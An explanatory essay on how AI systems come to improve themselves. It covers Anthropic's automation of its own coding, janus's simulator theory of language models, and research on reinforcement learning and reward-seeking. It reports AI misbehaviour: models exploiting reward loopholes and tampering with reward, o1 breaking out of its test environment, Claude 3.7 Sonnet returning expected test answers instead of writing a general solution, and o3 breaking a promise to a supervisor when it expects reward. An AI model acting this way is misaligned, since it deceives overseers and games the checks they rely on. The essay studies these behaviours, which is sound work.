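By 2026 language models were doing a large part of the work at the companies that develop them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some of the most detailed figures. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By November the figure for new code had passed 90%, according to the company's amended filing to sell shares to the public, as reported in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold* (Linford, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Research progress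 may not have risen as much, because code is only a means to research results and has become much easier to write.

Anthropic also gives each new model the same research task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code three times as fast on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast.

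Choosing what to investigate is harder to automate. Anthropic showed its models research sessions that stopped just before a human researcher made a mistake. Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for a model from November 2025. The test includes only cases where the researcher erred, so it does not show that the model has better judgement than researchers in general. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026).

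Speeding up code suits automation because a program can measure how fast each version runs and reject thousands of failed attempts. No such program exists for deciding which research questions matter. Drexler expected something like this in 2019, when he wrote that automated searches would depend on human insight to define what to search for. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that models will become central to AI development, but that friction and repeated work will keep progress closer to linear than explosive. Anthropic, which expects more, acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor without people, and that reaching that point is not inevitable, but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. By November, the company's filing said that AI might be about to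 accelerate research enough to cross a threshold in the company's safety policy.

Drexler was right about how this improvement would happen. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a guide to his more recent work, includes the lesson that recursive improvement looks much more inevitable than recursive self-improvement. People at Google and Anthropic have made recursive improvement a company project. They pay for the computing power, assign the work and decide which models to release. None of the reported gains depended on a model wanting to become more capable.

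Drexler was wrong to expect mostly narrow, separate systems. The Claude models that write Anthropic's code also suggest research steps and serve its customers, and their work goes into building the next Claude. Anthropic's procedures still keep Drexler's separation between developer and product, since a released model does not retrain itself, but models from the same family now serve as both. People could also come to direct less of the research without anyone deciding that they should. If models led most of a laboratory's research, its staff could end up only approving projects, much as the players in advanced chess came to approve moves.

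## Language models as simulators, and what changed when they were trained to act

Language models surprised AI safety researchers as much as they surprised Drexler, because most theories of dangerous AI were about agents. In 2022 the pseudonymous researcher janus, who had been working at the AI company Conjecture, published an essay arguing that a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 was better described as a "simulator", which could imitate an agent, an oracle or a tool without being any of them.

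### A law of physics for text

A basic language model learns from one exercise, repeated over an enormous quantity of text. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that could come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce its total error:

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the error is 0.69, and if it gave 0.9, the error is about 0.11. To produce new text, ordinary software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the passage and runs the model again.

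Repeating this step can produce a story whose characters make plans and try to persuade one another. janus compared the model to the laws of physics, which govern both rocks and people but have no aims. janus called the model the simulator, and called the characters and processes in the text it produces simulacra. On this analogy, a character's mistake need not show a limit of the model, just as a student's failed exam doesn't show a flaw in the laws of physics.

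janus argued that a predictor can simulate agents with any goal and any degree of competence, up to the limit of its own ability, and called this the prediction orthogonality thesis. A model can get better at prediction without it or its characters getting better at pursuing goals, because the people who wrote the training text were often confused and wanted incompatible things. Much of what they wrote, such as the year in a timestamp, did not express a goal.

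A simulator also differs from Karnofsky's tool. Programmers designed Google Maps to find good routes, whereas a basic language model responds to a question with whatever would plausibly follow it in a document. That could be a correct answer, a common mistake or another question.

### What prediction rewards

Some people had described GPT as an agent whose only interest was playing roles. janus replied that an agent that cared about predicting text would have the usual instrumental goals, such as making text easier to predict, improving itself and avoiding being shut down. GPT's training encourages none of this, because the training text is fixed and nobody scores the consequences of the model's output. Bengio and colleagues later made the same argument about their own predictor.

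Omohundro's chess robot can spend time improving its search algorithms so that it wins more games later. A predictor in training can't do anything equivalent, because its only output is a list of probabilities, which cannot alter its own code or the passages it will be given next. The training process improves its predictions without any action by the model.

janus noted that a language model has no direct incentive to control its prompt, the text it has to continue, but that a character it simulates might try to if the character understood the situation. Although janus's remark did not cover self-improvement, the same reasoning extends to it. If a user asks for a story about Omohundro's chess robot, a realistic continuation may have the robot rewrite its search code. The robot has a reason to do so within the story, even if the model has none.

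janus's conclusion assumes that the network has learned only to predict. Training might instead leave it with preferences about the consequences of its output, though janus saw no particular reason why those preferences would be about predicting text. The network might also use goal-directed reasoning internally to work out a single prediction.

One later reviewer thought the essay's central thesis was wrong. Some web pages show a hash, a scrambled code calculated from a piece of text, followed by the text itself. A model reading from left to right sees the hash first, so it would have to work backwards to predict the text. Simulating the page's author would not help, because the author started with the text. The reviewer thought that models mostly solve whatever problems they need to solve to make predictions, and that scoring one token at a time explained their behaviour better than simulation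 did. A defender answered that the simulated world is the text itself, and that the model supplies a rule for how the text develops and need not reproduce the author's thinking.

Both accounts lead to the same conclusion about self-improvement, because both depend on how training scores the model. A commenter raised a complication that janus had also noticed, which is that training shapes how a model processes early words partly by how well that processing helps it predict later ones. This lets the model prepare for the rest of a passage, but it still has no influence over what the passage contains.

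### Giving a character the means to act

A character's plans matter more when software carries them out. If a model writes a command to copy some files, a scaffold can run it, return the result and prompt the model for the next one. janus cited an argument by the writer Veedrac that a model's output can have the same effects as a dangerous agent's even if the model does not care about consequences. Tallinn had made a similar point about attaching a "master" program to an oracle.

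The simulator view's partial reply is that characters in a language model are short-lived. A villain who wants to become more intelligent can vanish when the scene changes, and the model will write the obstacle that defeats the villain as readily as it wrote the ambition.

A scaffold can remove much of this protection by restoring the character at every step. Suppose the scaffold begins each prompt with an instruction to maximise a company's profit over the coming year, followed by notes on progress so far. The model may still have no stake in the company, but the combined system now has a year-long goal. If the system can also edit the scaffold, it can improve itself and has enough time to benefit.

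### From predicting text to getting results

Developers who wanted useful agents also changed the training. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The aim is to increase the average reward:

J = E[R(y)]

Here y is an attempt by the model and R(y) is its score. In the earlier formula the text was fixed, so a text predictor could not avoid a difficult sentence. Now the model's output determines what the grader sees, so the model can avoid what it does badly. janus described an image generator that had learned to fool a second program trained to spot fakes. It always drew anime characters in poses that hid their hands, because hands are hard to draw.

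*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* tested how readily language models learn to exploit flaws in their training. "Capability-seeking" describes training meant to raise ability, not models that seek ability themselves. The experiments used four games with different loopholes, including one that let models tamper with their reward and another that involved self-evaluation. Models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

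Reinforcement learning could encourage self-improvement too, if the benefit arrives before the grader scores the task. A coding agent with four hours to fix a large program might spend 20 minutes building itself a better search tool. If the tool helps it fix more faults, training will strengthen the habit of building tools. An improvement that only helped a different agent next month would not raise this agent's score. Longer training tasks therefore reward more kinds of self-improvement.

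Developers could also reward improvement directly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with what they think will help them get it. A company might reward an agent for making its own software faster because faster software is useful. The agent could then learn to value speed for its own sake and keep pursuing it when it no longer helped the company. Omohundro derived the desire for self-improvement from some other goal, so he did not need to assume a drive of this kind.

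### Whether long tasks require wanting

Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky, argues more generally that useful agents will behave as if they want things. Long tasks in the real world rarely go to plan, so to finish one, an agent has to notice each obstacle, find a way around it and return to its original target. An observer would describe this behavior as wanting the target, whatever is happening inside the machine.

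A simple model shows why long tasks put more pressure on persistence. Suppose a task has n steps, an obstacle appears at each step with probability q, and the agent overcomes an obstacle with probability r. Its chance of finishing is

P(success) = (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ

If q = 0.1, an agent that overcomes half its obstacles succeeds at a five-step task 77% of the time, and one that overcomes 99% of them almost always succeeds. On a hundred-step task, the first agent succeeds less than 1% of the time and the second about 90%. Training on long tasks would therefore favour the persistent agent far more strongly than training on short ones.

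*Aren't AIs just tools?*, in the book's online supplement, makes the related argument that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests. Another is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes returned the answers a test expected instead of writing a general solution, and which users accused of hiding this. Developers have commercial reasons to continue this training. By 2025 OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and xAI were all promoting agents, and customers wanted systems that could complete longer jobs.

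These cases are evidence of initiative on assigned tasks. The supplement also mentions two OpenAI researchers who reported in July 2025 that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself, but the researchers had chosen that project. Persistence leads an agent to improve itself without being asked only when its own limitations are among the obstacles and removing them is worth the time.

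Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, argues that most of these systems' capability lies in a predictor that is not an agent. If he is right, people could use the same predictor to check an agent's work without giving the checker long-term goals. Goals would also be less likely to spread through the whole system merely because it becomes more capable.

But a small addition can determine what a large predictor does, as the year-long profit instruction showed. The balance may also be changing, since Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) say in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* that the computing power devoted to reinforcement learning is growing rapidly. Even if prediction still supplies most of a model's knowledge, reinforcement learning can change how the model uses it.

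### Assistants as characters

A commenter defending janus's essay observed that the assistant people talk to as Claude or ChatGPT is itself a simulacrum. On this view, developers take a model that could continue a text as almost anyone and train it to respond reliably as one character. Whether the assistant would want to improve itself then depends partly on that character, which might be conscientious and stop when the assigned work is done, or ambitious and look for ways to gain influence.

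Training on a narrow task can affect the character more widely. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its winnings in repeated rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player can profit by betraying a cooperative partner. The model learned to betray its partner and also became more selfish in unrelated tests, including the Dictator Game, where one player decides how much money to share with another. A natural explanation is that training strengthened a selfish character as well as teaching the model a winning move, but a general habit of maximising the model's own payoff would produce similar results.

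The effect can also help developers. Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train a model on realistic situations that called for truthfulness, fairness and acceptance of correction. The model's behaviour improved on most of the more than 50 tests used. A model's character after reinforcement learning therefore depends on what the training rewards and on the character the model had before, and not every model is pushed towards the same ruthlessness.

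### Measuring the pursuit of reward

A model can do well in reinforcement learning because it cares about the task or because it aims to satisfy the grader. Both motives produce the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues separated these motives by changing what models believed about their graders.

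The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took four versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of a training run aimed at capability, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which claimed that the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. Other pairs set the grader against OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. For a style *f*, the grader gap is

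gap = rate of *f* when the grader prefers *f* − rate of *f* when the grader prefers the opposite

The other authority always prefers the opposite of what the grader prefers. If a model used double quotation marks in 80% of its programs in the first condition and 30% in the second, its gap would be 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Comparing the two copies helps rule out two other explanations, that the model liked one style or that it assumed users wanted whatever the grader wanted.

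The average gap across 14 coding tests grew during training. There was much less change in conflicts between authorities other than the grader, so later versions had not simply become more responsive to authority. The gap clearly grew on short programming problems, but results were mixed on some other tests, including a set of more realistic programming exercises.

The researchers then tested what happens when honesty conflicts with finishing a task. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its work. The table shows the share of attempts in which it broke the promise.

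| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version could behave honestly, but its honesty depended heavily on what it predicted would earn a reward. In an example from a shorter account of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a user asked a late version for a random odd number. Stray text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

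To check whether the measure responds to training that should increase reward-seeking, the team tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat for reward. The average gap in one coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

It is unclear how general the o3 result is. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to replicate it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so this does not overturn the finding about o3, but it is evidence against assuming that any reinforcement learning will produce a reward-seeker.

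### Why varied training might favour general strategies

Recent mathematical work tries to explain why training strengthens some tendencies and not others. Soubki and colleagues derived a version of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread through a population. Its simplest form, leaving out changes within individuals, is

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

Here z̄ is the average level of a trait, w is reproductive success and w̄ is average success. For a language model, the population is its possible responses. Suppose that half of them involve reading the grading script, and that these succeed 60% of the time and the rest 40%. If training increases the probability of each response in proportion to its success, the share that read the script rises from 50% to 60%.

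A trait can spread in this way without causing success, as long as it tends to occur in successful responses. Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking", and their estimates closely matched the changes they observed in trained language models. A habit of self-improvement could spread because it raises scores or because it accompanies something else that does.

More varied training may also favour AIs that reason about what will earn reward. *Physics of RL* presents a simplified model in which an AI can succeed either through such reasoning or by learning a separate skill for each environment. Suppose training allows 1,000 attempts, split evenly between environments. With ten environments, each skill gets 100 attempts' practice, but with 100 environments it gets only ten. If reasoning about reward transfers well, it can benefit from all 1,000 attempts in either case.

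The result depends on assumptions about transfer and on the general strategy having some advantage. The model also treats each response as either reward-seeking or not, which its author acknowledges is unrealistic. A commenter pointed out that arithmetic also works across many environments, so a general strategy need not be dangerous. Building better tools for oneself could be another general strategy if the tools helped with many kinds of task, but applying the model to it means extending the model beyond reward-seeking.

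*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) places such arguments in a broader framework that distinguishes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. Apollo Research developed the framework with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the team tested it on several models and training methods.

### Reward, resources and self-improvement

Seeking reward, seeking resources and seeking self-improvement are easy to confuse because one agent could do all three. A coding agent seeks reward if it alters its work to please the grader. It seeks resources if it rents more servers than the job needs, and it seeks self-improvement if it rewrites its own software to become more capable. Højmark and colleagues measured only reward seeking. An agent that returns an even number to please a grader does not gain resources or become more capable by doing so.

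Whether a reward-seeking AI would want to improve itself depends on how far ahead it looks. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high score on its current task. Such an AI would improve itself only if the change came in time to raise that score. *Fitness-Seekers* also considers AIs that want developers to deploy them, regardless of reward. That goal extends beyond the current task, so such an AI could have a reason to make itself more capable than competing models.

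Some agents might also pursue reward as a means to another end, such as avoiding changes to their goals or gaining influence later. These agents would fit Omohundro's argument much better than agents that value reward itself. Højmark and colleagues' test does not distinguish the two kinds, because both change their behaviour when their beliefs about the grader change.

Researchers could test this directly by giving agents an assignment unrelated to self-improvement and letting them edit their own scaffold, without mentioning self-improvement. They could vary how much work remained while keeping the effort required for an upgrade the same. If the agents had the drive Omohundro predicted, they would upgrade themselves more often when more work remained, because they would have longer to benefit. Researchers would also need to check whether the agents kept upgrading themselves after it stopped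 helping with the assignment. Otherwise, they could mistake building a useful tool for the job for a desire for greater ability.
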